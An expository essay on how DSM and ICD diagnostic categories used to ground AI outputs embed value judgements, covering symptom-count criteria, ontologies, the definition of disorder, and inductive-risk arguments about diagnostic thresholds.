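# Value Judgements in the Classifications That Ground AI Outputs: The Case of Psychiatric Diagnosis

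## Diagnostic manuals, ontologies and values

Developers of AI systems often ground a model's answers in an outside reference, such as a database or a diagnostic manual, so that the model can draw its answers from the reference or a person can check them against it. In psychiatry, an obvious reference is a manual that sorts mental disorders into categories and gives rules for diagnosing each. A system grounded in such a manual might output the sentence "this patient meets criteria for major depressive disorder". What would make that sentence true?

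A clinician could use the manual to check the part of the AI's answer that concerns the patient. The rest of the answer concerns the manual itself. People chose its criteria and decided that they mark out a disorder, and checking the output against the manual does not test that decision.

### The two manuals

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). The first edition appeared in 1952 and the current one, DSM-5-TR, in 2022, though the APA posted further changes to the criteria and text in September 2025. According to the APA's *About DSM*, the manual has three parts: an official list of disorders, a set of diagnostic criteria for each, and descriptive text. It contains no treatment guidelines.

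The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), published by the World Health Organization (WHO), covers the whole of medicine. It dates back to the nineteenth century, and health authorities use it mainly to compare causes of death and illness between places and over time. The newest edition, ICD-11, took effect in January 2022. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that it has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories and that 132 countries are at some stage of implementing it. In May 2024, when the count was also 132, only 14 countries and areas had begun to collect or report data with it, according to WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)*. The United States still codes with ICD-10-CM, its own modification of the previous edition.

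The American Psychiatric Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* page calls DSM and ICD "companion publications". DSM supplies the criteria and ICD the code numbers, so an American psychiatrist who diagnoses from DSM writes an ICD code on the insurance claim.

Many people besides clinicians rely on these categories. In the encyclopedia entry *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM)*, Rachel Cooper (2017) describes researchers around the world who select study subjects by DSM diagnosis, and American insurers who routinely want a DSM diagnosis before they pay for care. Some schools must give extra support to children with particular diagnoses. Governments use ICD codes to plan services and allocate money, and the WHO now promotes ICD-11 as a foundation for training clinical AI.

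Sources differ on which of these users the DSM categories were made for. *Understanding Ontologies* (2022), a chapter of a report by the US National Academies, says that the management and reimbursement of care drove the development of the categories, rather than the needs of scientists. But according to Cooper's history, Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the third edition (DSM-III, 1980), had spent years writing diagnostic criteria for researchers, and one aim of that edition was to let them pick out similar groups of patients reliably. Reimbursement did much to spread the manual and make it hard to change, but it was not its makers' only concern.

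### How a symptom count works

The first two editions of DSM gave a short description of a typical patient, and the clinician chose the description that fitted best. DSM-III replaced the descriptions with checklists. The current checklist for major depression, which the 2022 revision left as it was in 2013, has nine items:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a marked change in weight or appetite
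4. too little sleep or too much
5. agitation or slowness that other people can see
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
8. trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) requires at least five of the nine symptoms within the same two weeks, as a change from how the patient functioned before. At least one must be a core symptom, which is the first or second on the list. The symptoms must also cause "clinically significant distress or impairment", and neither a drug nor another medical condition may account for them. To diagnose major depressive disorder, the clinician must also establish that a psychotic disorder does not explain the episode better, and that the patient has never had a manic or hypomanic episode (a spell of abnormally high mood and energy)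 other than one caused by a drug or another illness.

A rule like this, which requires only some of the listed symptoms, is called polythetic, and it allows very different patients into one category. There are 256 ways to have five or more of nine symptoms. Of these, 29 include neither core symptom, which leaves 227 that meet the symptom requirement. The National Academies point out that two people with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. For example, one patient may have low mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue, while another has loss of interest, excessive sleep, guilt, poor concentration and thoughts of suicide. The only item they share is disturbed sleep, which is insomnia in one and excessive sleep in the other.

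A program that finds five symptoms in a medical record has also done only the easier part of a diagnosis. Many mental disorders have no clear biological marker, so symptom lists alone cannot fully separate normal states from pathological ones. The American Psychiatric Association's *Use of the Manual* (2022), in the Desk Reference to the Diagnostic Criteria From DSM-5-TR, explains that the requirement of distress or impairment therefore sets the threshold. It calls deciding whether a patient meets this requirement "an inherently difficult clinical judgment". It also warns against using the criteria like a cookbook, and allows a clinician to diagnose someone who falls just short of the full count if the symptoms are persistent and severe. After a bereavement or financial ruin, the clinician has to weigh the patient's history and the way people in that culture express distress.

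The sentence is also incomplete unless it names the manual. ICD-11 requires five symptoms out of ten, so a patient could meet the symptom count in one manual but not in the other. Such a count is somewhat unusual in ICD-11. *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter* describes an effort to avoid "algorithmic pseudoprecision" by using symptom counts and exact durations only where the evidence supports them.

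In *DSM disorders and their criteria*, the psychiatrist Kendler (2017) distinguishes two views of how meeting the DSM criteria, judgement calls included, relates to having major depressive disorder. On the constitutive view, having the disorder is nothing more than meeting the criteria. On the indexical view, the criteria are fallible signs of a condition that researchers do not yet understand well, much as a fever is a fallible sign of infection. Kendler defends the indexical view. The most persuasive argument is that if the criteria simply were the disorder, they could never lead to a misdiagnosis, yet committees revise them on the assumption that they can be wrong.

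An earlier study, Kendler's *The Phenomenology of Major Depression* (2016), gives this some empirical support. Kendler found 18 symptoms and signs of depression in 19 psychiatric textbooks published between 1899 and 1956. The DSM criteria for major depression or for melancholia, one of its subtypes, covered ten of them. Seventeen of the textbooks described slow or hesitant speech and 14 described anxiety, but neither is among the nine DSM criteria for major depression. This shows that the modern list is a selection, though not that it is a bad one, since a good checklist has to be short and easy to apply.

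The two views may be less opposed than they look. Physicists used thermometers to measure temperature while they were still working out what temperature was, and diagnostic criteria could likewise serve as a provisional definition that later research corrects. Even so, saying that someone "meets criteria for" a disorder claims less than saying that they "have" it, and readers of a system's output may not notice which phrase it uses.

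### From a list to a formal ontology

The DSM is a book for trained clinicians, and software usually needs a stricter specification. A classification, or taxonomy, is a set of categories, often arranged in a hierarchy, with rules for placing cases in them. An ontology formally specifies the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, in a form that software can use.

The most widely cited definition of an ontology comes from the computer scientist Gruber, who worked in the early 1990s on how computer systems could share knowledge. The National Academies give it as a "formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization" and explain each term. A conceptualization is an abstract view of which concepts matter in a domain and how they relate. "Explicit" means that the developer has spelled out the concepts and the limits on their use, and "formal" means that a machine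 can read the result and that its terms have well-defined meanings. "Shared" means that people in the field accept it.

This definition does not require the shared view to be correct. Some ontology builders, the ontological realists, reject it because they hold that the terms of an ontology stand for things in objective reality, with no conceptualization in between. On Gruber's account, an entry for major depressive disorder in a disease ontology records what a profession has agreed on. A realist would read the same entry as a claim that the disorder exists.

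Ontologies in the broad sense run from plain lists to formal logic. The National Academies arrange examples from the behavioral sciences in this order:

| Form | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled list | Defined terms | Social and behavioral determinants of health |
| Thesaurus | Terms grouped by closeness, with the exact relation unstated | Thesaurus of Psychological Index Terms |
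| Loose hierarchy | Described categories under broader headings | DSM |
| Taxonomy | Which classes are subclasses of which | Big Five personality traits |
| Formal logic | Classes, properties and constraints that software can reason with | Behaviour Change Intervention Ontology |

For example, a list of diagnoses contains the name "major depressive disorder". A taxonomy adds that this is a kind of depressive disorder. A formal logic could add a constraint, such as that nobody in the class has had a manic episode of the kind the criteria exclude. Software could then flag any record that breaks the constraint.

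Sharp, Kaplan and Strauman (2023), in *The Use of Ontologies to Accelerate the Behavioral Sciences*, call the DSM a relatively loose and problematic hierarchy, partly because it contains catch-all entries and partly because it doesn't state the relations between entries in a form that allows automated classification. Somebody has to translate it before a formal system can use it. Some ontologies of mental illness are already formal. The National Academies' chapter *Engineering Behavioral Ontologies* (2022) lists one, the Mental Disease Ontology, with 1,127 classes. The chapter also stresses that people make the key decisions about which terms and relations to include, and that literature reviews rarely settle those decisions.

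A knowledge graph is a related structure that mostly stores particular facts. The definition is contested, but *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) offers an inclusive one. On this definition, a knowledge graph is any graph that people build to collect and share knowledge about the real world. Its nodes stand for things, such as cities or patients, and its edges stand for the relations between those things. "Santiago is the capital of Chile" can be stored as one edge. A general statement such as "all capitals are cities" needs an ontology or a rule, and software can combine the two statements to derive that Santiago is a city. Similarly, if a graph links a patient to major depressive disorder and an ontology classifies major depressive disorder as a mental disorder, software can conclude that the patient has a mental disorder. The inference is valid, but the conclusion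 is only as reliable as the two statements it is drawn from.

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of value

Reliability is the degree to which different assessors, or repeated assessments, put the same case in the same category. Two examiners who mark the same written driving test from the same answer key will nearly always agree on who passed, so the marking is reliable. Validity is the degree to which a category picks out what it is meant to pick out and supports the inferences drawn from it. If many people who pass are dangerous drivers, "passed" is not a valid category for identifying safe drivers, even if the examiners agree on who passed.

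DSM-III was largely an attempt to make psychiatric diagnosis more reliable. A comparison published in 1971 had alarmed the profession by indicating that American and British psychiatrists were diagnosing schizophrenia very differently, so DSM-III used explicit checklists. Validity was supposed to follow, because once researchers could pick out similar patients, they would find the causes of each disorder and refine its category. By the early 2000s, as Cooper recounts, many were disappointed with the progress, and some suspected that the categories themselves were holding research back by grouping patients with different problems together. According to *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder*, a review of the genetics literature, selecting patients by DSM criteria gives geneticists a more standardized and reliable group than patients' own reports do, but the group may have little or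 no relation to any underlying biological entity.

Philosophers use the term epistemic values for standards that serve the pursuit of truth, such as reliability, validity and predictive accuracy. Non-epistemic values are moral, social, political, economic or aesthetic. The preparation of DSM-5 (2013) involved both kinds. A workgroup's proposal to separate hoarding disorder from obsessive-compulsive disorder had epistemic support in evidence that the two differ in symptoms, response to drugs and course as people age. Under the guidelines for new diagnoses, workgroups were also to consider whether the harm from adopting a diagnosis would exceed the benefit to the people affected, and the harms considered included stigma and unnecessary treatment. A committee cannot determine from predictive accuracy how much stigma is worth accepting in exchange for access to care.

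This shows that non-epistemic values influenced the decision to adopt categories. The claim that the categories themselves contain value judgements needs a separate argument.

### Whether it is a disorder, and which one

In disputes about psychiatric diagnosis, people tend to conflate the question of whether a condition is a disorder at all with that of how to divide disorders from one another.

Gay activists who demanded in the early 1970s that the American Psychiatric Association remove homosexuality from DSM were denying that it belonged in the manual at all. The dispute over the hoarding proposal was mostly about where to place a condition within the manual. Few people involved doubted that severe hoarders needed help, and the workgroup asked whether their condition was a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder or something separate.

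Evidence bears differently on the questions of which conditions are disorders and how disorders divide. Researchers who want to know how disorders divide can study which symptoms occur together, what runs in families or who responds to which drug. The National Academies describe one such project, which took patients with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder with psychosis and regrouped them by tests of cognitive control and sensorimotor activity. The patients fell into three groups that cut across the diagnoses. Whether these groups should replace the old categories depends on what a clinician or researcher needs a category for, but the researchers could not simply have chosen the grouping they found. They did assume, though, that all the patients were ill. A statistical method can sort whatever conditions its users put into it, so the users have already judged which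 conditions are disorders when they choose what to include.

The threshold for major depression affects both the boundaries between diagnoses and the boundary between illness and unhappiness. If it were lowered from five symptoms to four, some people whom clinicians now place in a residual category such as "other specified depressive disorder" would be diagnosed with major depression instead. Some people who now have no diagnosis would also receive one, and it is disputed whether they are ill or only unhappy.

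## How a diagnostic category can contain a value judgement

A category is value-laden if its definition, boundary or use depends on a non-epistemic value judgement. Philosophers have offered four main arguments that psychiatric categories are value-laden. In these arguments, the value judgement lies in the wording of the criteria, the position of a threshold, the choice of one classification over another, or the claims researchers make using a category.

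According to Wang, in *Values, Disagreement, and Psychiatric Classification*, the dispute is over whether non-epistemic values should influence a classification. A history of prejudiced diagnoses would not settle it, because a defender of value-free psychiatry can admit that such values have often influenced classifications and call those cases mistakes. Arguments against value-free psychiatry therefore have to show that value judgements belong in the categories, or at least that psychiatry would lose something it needs if they were removed.

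### The argument from definition

Schizophrenia is the usual example. To diagnose it using the DSM, a clinician must find both characteristic symptoms, such as delusions or hallucinations (Criterion A), and "social/occupational dysfunction" (Criterion B). Under Criterion B, the patient's work, relationships or self-care must have been markedly below their earlier level for much of the time since the disturbance began. If the disturbance began in childhood or adolescence, the clinician instead asks whether the patient has failed to reach the expected level.

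Wang sets out an argument from this criterion that goes back to the psychiatrist and philosopher K. W. M. Fulford and others:

1. A clinician cannot diagnose schizophrenia by the DSM criteria without judging whether the patient meets Criterion B.
2. To judge this, the clinician must apply norms about work, relationships and self-care, and must decide how much harm makes a decline a marked one.
3. Judgements about norms and harms are value judgements.
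4. So a clinician cannot diagnose schizophrenia by the DSM criteria without making value judgements.

Fulford (2011), in *Neuroscience and Values*, divides the criterion into the factual claim that someone's functioning has changed and the value judgement that it has changed for the worse. The paper's example is Simon, a 40-year-old American lawyer whose colleagues had begun legal action that threatened his career. He prayed at an altar in his front room and found that candle wax had marked certain words in his Bible. He was fully convinced that this, and similar events that followed, were messages from God giving him a special mission.

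Under the ICD edition of the time, Simon's experiences looked like delusional perception, which suggests schizophrenia or another psychotic illness. But he drew strength from them, won his case and had a successful career afterwards. Under DSM-IV he met Criterion A but not Criterion B, so he did not have schizophrenia. Fulford writes elsewhere that, according to epidemiological research, harmless psychotic experiences are far from unusual.

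Other criteria contain evaluative words. *Facts and Values in Psychiatric Diagnosis*, by Fulford, Broome and colleagues, gives examples from DSM-IV, including "bizarre" delusions and a conduct disorder criterion that mentions violating other people's basic rights or "major age-appropriate norms or rules".

One objection to Criterion B is that poor functioning is an effect of schizophrenia and should not be part of its definition. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* describes someone with schizophrenia who hears commands from God but has no distress or impairment. If that person is ill, Criterion B wrongly rules out the diagnosis. A committee could delete the criterion, describe the symptoms in neutral language and record functioning elsewhere. The WHO already has a separate classification for it.

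Fulford and colleagues reply that removing value judgements from the criteria would produce a classification of conditions, like a meteorologist's classification of clouds. A psychiatric manual is supposed to list disorders, so somebody would still have to judge which conditions are bad enough to count. Knowing the causes of a condition would not settle the question either. If researchers found that the brains of heterosexual and homosexual people differed, the finding would not show that either orientation was a disorder.

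This argument is a good reply to anyone who wants a manual of disorders and thinks neutral wording is enough to make it value-free. But it depends on "disorder" being an evaluative word, which some philosophers deny.

### Hempel, Boorse and Wakefield on a value-free core

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel spoke at a 1959 conference in New York that shaped the later editions of both manuals. Fulford and colleagues recount that he noticed terms with "valuational aspects" in the classifications of the day and expected these to disappear as psychiatry became more scientific. He could therefore accept that a clinician in 1959 had to make value judgements while denying that psychiatric criteria would always require them.

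The evidence so far goes against Hempel's prediction. According to Fulford and colleagues, value terms were more evident in DSM-IV than in any earlier edition of either manual. This doesn't refute Hempel, because he set no deadline, and a defender could say that the biology psychiatry needs has not been developed yet.

Fulford draws on the moral philosopher R. M. Hare for a different explanation of why psychiatry looks more value-laden than the rest of medicine. Nearly everyone wants the same things from a strawberry, so a listener can infer from "a good strawberry" that it is red and sweet, and the phrase starts to sound like a plain description. People want different things from pictures, so a listener learns little from "a good picture" about what the picture looks like, and the phrase still sounds like praise. Fulford thinks "a bad heart" is like "a good strawberry", because people agree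 about what they want from a heart. Psychiatrists deal with emotion, desire, belief and sexuality, where people want very different things. If this is right, psychiatry looks more value-laden than cardiology because people agree less about what they want, and better neuroscience would not change that. Fulford acknowledges that Hare's analysis is far from universally accepted.

The philosopher Christopher Boorse argues instead that whether a heart is bad is a biological fact. He defines the function of an organ or process as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction, and he counts the organ or process as diseased when it works well below the level typical of the species for that age and sex. On this account, kidneys that filter far less blood than is typical are diseased whether or not anybody minds. Boorse reserves values for a separate concept, illness, which covers diseases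 that are bad for the person and deserve treatment. The psychiatrist R. E. Kendell also wanted a scientific, value-free definition of disorder, as Ashouri (2015) notes.

Boorse thus denies that identifying a dysfunction requires social norms. Someone who takes this view can accept what Fulford says about Criterion B and reply that the criterion concerns the consequences of schizophrenia, which is a disease because of a failure inside the person.

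A purely biological standard may include too much. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* points out that any deviation from the standard could then count as a disorder, even in people who neither suffer nor are impaired. The paper adds that a purely value-based concept has the opposite problem, because it risks psychiatrists treating behavior as pathological when society dislikes it.

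Jerome Wakefield's "harmful dysfunction" account tries to avoid both problems. On this account a condition is a disorder only if it meets two requirements:

- The condition harms the person, or deprives them of a benefit, by the standards of their culture.
- It results from the failure of an internal mechanism to perform a function for which evolution designed it.

For example, *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* contrasts reading disorder with illiteracy in someone who was never taught to read. Both can do a great deal of harm, but only reading disorder involves a failed internal mechanism.

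*Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach* calls this account a hybrid because it adds a value component, harm, to the kind of factual component Boorse relies on. The value component can vary a good deal. According to *What are Mental Disorders?*, the amount of suffering required to count as pathological differs between periods and cultures.

The word "dysfunction" has two uses, which makes Wakefield's disagreement with Fulford easy to misread. *What is in a name?*, a review of fifty years of definitions of mental disorder, finds that some authors use the word for a malfunction inside the person and others for difficulty in coping with daily life. Wakefield means the malfunction, while Criterion B is about daily life. So Wakefield can agree with Fulford that diagnosing a disorder takes a value judgement, because a disorder has to be harmful. But Wakefield denies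 that the malfunction is also a matter of value, and holds that without a malfunction, no amount of social disapproval can make a condition a disorder.

This compromise seems reasonable in principle, but for many mental processes nobody has established what the relevant mechanisms are or what they evolved to do. When a patient is in deep and lasting distress, a clinician usually infers, largely from the distress itself, that an internal mechanism has failed. The factual requirement therefore gives little independent protection against a bad value judgement, though it might give more as knowledge of the biology improves.

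### The argument from consequences

Even if Boorse is right and biologists could measure how well every mental mechanism works, someone would still have to choose how far below the typical level a mechanism must fall to count as diseased. Boorse concedes that this choice is a matter of convention. The argument from consequences is about choices of this kind.

It is an application of a more general argument about inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements because of this risk. The name comes from Hempel, and the most influential modern version is by Heather Douglas. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, gives a step-by-step reconstruction of Douglas's argument. Applied to a diagnostic threshold, it goes roughly as follows:

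1. Scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, including a responsibility to consider the predictable consequences of their errors.
2. Any threshold will produce false positives (people diagnosed without having the condition) and false negatives (people who have it and go undiagnosed). Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, and raising it does the opposite.
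3. Both kinds of error have predictable consequences for people's lives.
4. Evidence can show how common each error is, but weighing one against the other requires a non-epistemic value judgement.
5. So the people who set the threshold should make such a judgement.

According to Wang, false positives can bring stigma and unnecessary drugs and take scarce care away from people who need it more, while false negatives can leave people in distress and unable to work. Wang also notes that many more people have mild symptoms than severe ones. But some psychiatrists argue that including mild conditions reduces stigma, because the public learns that mental disorders are common. Whether it does is an empirical question, so the disagreement about thresholds is partly about facts.

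Decision theory provides a formula for the rest. If the threshold is *t*, the expected cost per person assessed is:

Expected cost(*t*) = *C*<sub>FP</sub> × (1 − *p*) × FPR(*t*) + *C*<sub>FN</sub> × *p* × FNR(*t*)

Here *p* is the proportion of people who have the condition. FPR(*t*) is the proportion of people without the condition who are diagnosed with it, and FNR(*t*) is the proportion of people with the condition who are not diagnosed. *C*<sub>FP</sub> and *C*<sub>FN</sub> are the costs of one false positive and one false negative. For simplicity, correct decisions have a cost of zero.

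As an invented example, take 1,000 people, of whom 100 have some condition. A threshold of five symptoms misses 30 of the 100 and wrongly includes 45 of the other 900. A threshold of four misses only 15 but wrongly includes 108. Let each false positive cost one unit. The total costs are then:

| Threshold | False positives | False negatives | Total cost if a miss costs 3 | Total cost if a miss costs 6 |
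|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five symptoms | 45 | 30 | 135 | 225 |
| Four symptoms | 108 | 15 | 153 | 198 |

Lowering the threshold from five symptoms to four adds 63 false diagnoses and removes 15 missed cases, so the committee should lower it only if a missed case is more than 4.2 times as bad as a false diagnosis. Further research on these people could make the error counts more accurate and show what happens to those who are wrongly diagnosed or missed, but it could not show how many false diagnoses are worth accepting to avoid one missed case.

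The same trade-off applies to a single patient. A clinician minimises expected harm by diagnosing when the probability that the patient has the condition is above *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>). In the example, 78 people have exactly four symptoms, of whom 15 (about 19%) have the condition. The cut-off is 25% if a missed case is weighted three times as heavily as a false positive, and about 14% if it is weighted six times as heavily, so whether these people should get a diagnosis depends on the weight.

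The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let the people who act on them decide. A researcher could report that someone with four symptoms has a 19% chance of having the condition, and a clinic or the patient could choose the cut-off. Software that outputs a probability instead of a diagnosis roughly follows this advice. Jeffrey accepts that someone has to weigh how bad each kind of mistake would be, but denies that it has to be the scientist.

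Brown replies that the probability is itself an uncertain estimate, and that different statistical models give different estimates. Researchers also make many uncertain choices before they reach a probability, such as how to describe ambiguous data, and there are too many of these to hand over to someone else. Justin Biddle and Quill Kukla have extended the argument to the risks of error in such choices, beyond the acceptance or rejection of a hypothesis. Brown also argues that a report qualified enough to be safe may be too vague to use, and that deciding how much to qualify it is partly a value judgement.

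Isaac Levi made a different objection in 1960, that the standards of scientific inference already determine when scientists should accept a hypothesis. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, answers with the example of the first atomic bomb test in 1945. The physicists had to satisfy themselves that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. They put the chance at no more than about one in three million. That would have been safe enough for any other experiment, but the consequences of being wrong about this one were so terrible that the physicists needed a stricter standard than the ordinary one.

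Jeffrey's objection seems to have more merit than these replies allow, at least in psychiatry. Psychiatrists could report many conditions as a matter of degree, which would leave more of the weighing to patients and clinics. But requiring five symptoms for a diagnosis already means choosing a cut-off, and an insurer who wants a yes or a no needs one. So although the objection shows how to move a value judgement out of a classification, it does not show that a classification with thresholds lacks one.

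Brown attributes a more modest defence of value-free science to Menon and Stegenga. They accept that values should sometimes play a role, but recommend that scientists typically act as if science should be value-free and try to reduce the number of points at which different values would lead to different conclusions. Brown replies that scientists would need values to decide when it is safe to do this. Even if Brown is right, the advice is sensible for a committee choosing between two equally good criteria when only one depends on a contested norm.

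Talking about diagnostic errors assumes something like Kendler's indexical view. On the constitutive view, where the criteria are the disorder, lowering the threshold just means that more people have it. The argument still holds on that view, but the committee would be weighing the benefits and harms of giving people a diagnosis, without calling any of the diagnoses mistaken. Wang's own definition falls somewhere between the two views. It defines overdiagnosis as labelling states that "should have been considered normal", so even counting the errors may require a judgement about what ought to be normal.

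### The argument from the choice of ontology

People choose the concepts behind a classification as well as its thresholds. Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, imagines a biologist who wants to know whether there are two tiger species in the San Diego Zoo. Suppose the zoo has Bengal and Sumatran tigers. Under the biological species concept, populations belong to one species if they can produce fertile offspring of both sexes. The two kinds of tiger can, so there is one species. Under the phylogenetic species concept, a species is the smallest group of organisms that biologists can tell apart from others and that shares a pattern of ancestry and descent. Bengal and Sumatran tigers are different groups in this sense, so there are two species. The biologist cannot determine which concept to use by observing the tigers.

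Ludwig makes the same point about the statement that 35.9% of American adults are obese, which is true or false only given a definition of obesity. The usual definition is a body mass index of at least 30, and a lower cut-off would classify more people as obese even if no one gained weight. Whether grief can be depression likewise depends on how depression is defined.

The full argument has three premises:

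1. Whether a scientific statement is true can depend on which ontology scientists choose.
2. The choice of ontology often depends on non-epistemic values.
3. If the truth of scientific statements depends on non-epistemic values, scientists should give up the ideal of value-free science.

Ludwig gives two arguments for a link between ontologies and values. First, scientists choose categories that help explain what they want explained. For example, the biological species concept let researchers separate two mosquito species that look alike, and so explain where malaria occurred in Europe. That counts as a great success partly because people care about malaria. Second, values can influence the choice of categories directly. Recognizing the Alabama sturgeon as a distinct species meant putting it on the endangered species list, which an industrial group along the river strongly opposed. The dispute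 lasted until a lawsuit in 2000 forced the authorities to protect the fish.

The sturgeon example shows only that people had a stake in the classification, and many biologists would say that scientists should ignore the interests of the local industry. Ludwig's argument also needs the premise that there is more than one correct way to classify the fish. If there is, scientists cannot reject all non-epistemic values on the grounds that they lead away from the one true classification.

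Ludwig uses obesity only to show that truth depends on the ontology, but it is arguably also a better example of how values enter a classification. Body mass varies continuously, so choosing a cut-off requires deciding how much added health risk justifies a medical label. In this case, the argument from ontology overlaps with the argument from consequences.

A strong realist holds that exactly one ontology is correct, and so denies that there is any choice to make. Ludwig accepts that this view would defeat the argument but thinks few people hold it about biology or psychology. Believing that categories correspond to something real does not rule out a choice between them. Tigers really do differ in which animals they can breed with and in their ancestry, so both species concepts pick out real groups. Similarly, someone who believes that major depressive disorder is real could still accept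 that there are other, equally real ways of grouping the same patients.

A simpler way to resist the argument is to name the classification scheme being used. "There is one species on the biological concept and two on the phylogenetic concept" is true whatever anyone values. Ludwig agrees that scientists can sometimes talk like this, but replies that they can't always do so, because they have to decide what to look for before they collect data. For example, early research on domestic violence relied on definitions based largely on the experience of white middle-class families, and so failed to record much of what happened to other women. Researchers can compare a few definitions but not every possible one, and each definition contains terms, such as "intimate partner" or "physical abuse", that also need to be defined.

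This reply shows that scientists must choose a classification, but it does not quite show that truth depends on values. Once a sentence names its classification, values affect whether it is true only where the criteria leave value judgements to the clinician. "This patient meets the DSM-5-TR criteria for major depressive disorder" can be true even if the criteria are terrible. Values bear on whether to use those criteria, which is a more limited conclusion than Ludwig's.

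### Mixed claims

Researchers rarely stop at saying who has a disorder. They want to know what causes it and what it leads to, and the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's idea of a mixed claim applies to findings of this sort. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, counts a hypothesis as mixed if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
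2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement about the nature of that variable. (A prudential value concerns what is good for a person.)

One of Alexandrova's examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers can test this empirically by measuring commutes and surveying commuters, but they must first decide what well-being is. Psychologists have measured it as a balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with life, and as good functioning. Choosing between these is partly a judgement about what makes a life go well, and a researcher who reuses an earlier project's questionnaire makes that judgement implicitly.

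The argument for psychiatry adds the premise that definitions of mental disorders also presuppose value judgements. It therefore depends on the argument from definition, and someone who rejects that argument can reject this one too. For example, major depressive disorder requires clinically significant distress or impairment. If deciding what counts as significant is partly a value judgement, then the claim that unemployment increases the risk of the disorder is mixed. Alexandrova thinks that "unemployment" is also partly normative, because it depends on what it takes to be out of work involuntarily, so both terms in the claim may involve value judgements. The argument adds that a value judgement in a definition carries over into every causal or statistical finding that uses the category.

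Mixed claims resemble what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, unlike thin ones such as "good" and "right". Calling someone courageous, for instance, describes how they behave in danger and also praises them. But mixed claims are hypotheses, not concepts. Philosophers also disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated, and about whether moral claims state facts. Alexandrova wants rules for using mixed claims in science that people on either side of those debates could accept.

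Mixed claims also differ from inductive risk, which concerns how much evidence is enough. Even with perfect data on every commuter, researchers would still have to decide what to count as well-being. Alexandrova notes that mixed claims would remain value-laden even if scientists stopped letting moral considerations affect their standards of evidence.

The best-known case against letting such claims into science comes from Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961), which Alexandrova discusses at length. Nagel distinguishes appraising from estimating. Scientists appraise when they endorse an ideal and judge whether something meets it. They estimate when they judge how far something has the features the ideal specifies, which they can do without endorsing it. In Nagel's example, a physiologist can find out whether an animal has few enough red blood cells to count as anaemic without taking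 a view on whether anaemia is bad.

On this view, scientists should stick to estimating and can turn a mixed claim into a conditional one. "Happiness can reduce well-being" becomes "if well-being is good functioning over a lifetime, happiness can reduce it". Nagel's distinction also applies to Criterion B. A clinician might judge that a patient has fallen below the usual standards for work and self-care without endorsing those standards. Nagel can therefore accept that a definition contains a norm, but he denies that everyone who uses the definition must make their own value judgement.

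Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose what goes after the "if", and argues that none of three ways of leaving values out of that choice works well. Scientists could use whatever the community means by well-being, but people in one community disagree, and any way of resolving the disagreement is normative. They could study every conception of well-being, but there are too many, including some based on knowledge of God or meditative states. They could leave the choice to philosophers or democratic bodies, but value judgements come up throughout a study, and scientists often know things that help to make them. For example, developmental psychologists came to think that attachment matters for children's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions.

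Somebody therefore has to appraise, but not necessarily everyone who uses the category. A research assistant who counts symptoms from a fixed checklist is mostly estimating, and so is a program that applies the same checklist to medical records. The people who wrote the checklist did the appraising. But psychiatric criteria sometimes use words like "markedly" and "clinically significant", which leave some of the appraising to whoever applies them.

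### Value-laden categories and objectivity

Thomas Szasz, the best-known critic of psychiatry in the 1960s, concluded that mental illnesses were moral problems, not medical ones. *The new philosophy of psychiatry* reports that psychiatrists and philosophers have questioned both whether diagnosis is essentially evaluative and whether Szasz's conclusions would follow if it were. There are good reasons to think they would not follow.

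A category can depend on human interests while facts determine what belongs in it. *Defining mental illnesses* (Sisti, Young and Caplan, 2013) gives the example of hurricanes. People distinguish a hurricane from a tropical storm because they want to travel, farm and survive, but whether a given storm is a hurricane depends on its wind speed. Similarly, the paper argues that a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder can be value-laden and still be true of a patient. Feminist critics have shown that values about how women should behave have influenced the diagnosis, yet clinicians reliably observe the behavior, and most people would agree that it causes suffering.

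A value judgement doesn't have to be arbitrary, either. In the threshold example, anyone who thinks a missed case is six times as bad as a false diagnosis has a reason to require four symptoms, and different error rates could give them a reason to require five. People can also argue about whether six is the right weight, and change their minds when they learn what happens to patients who go undiagnosed. Sisti and colleagues go further and claim that a consensus already exists on core values such as dignity and self-determination. That may be true, but people who agree about dignity can still disagree about how many unneeded prescriptions to accept to avoid one missed case.

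Whether values make a classification less objective depends on how they are used. Hoyningen-Huene argues that inductive risk does not damage objectivity, because the fear of a terrible error can only make scientists demand more evidence. That fits the atomic bomb test, but it doesn't seem to be true in general. Alexandrova describes a case in which relatively little evidence may be enough to accept that a drug causes heart attacks. A diagnostic threshold can also move in either direction. Researchers would damage objectivity if they let a value replace evidence, for example by reporting fewer false positives than a study found on the grounds that the diagnosis brings people help.

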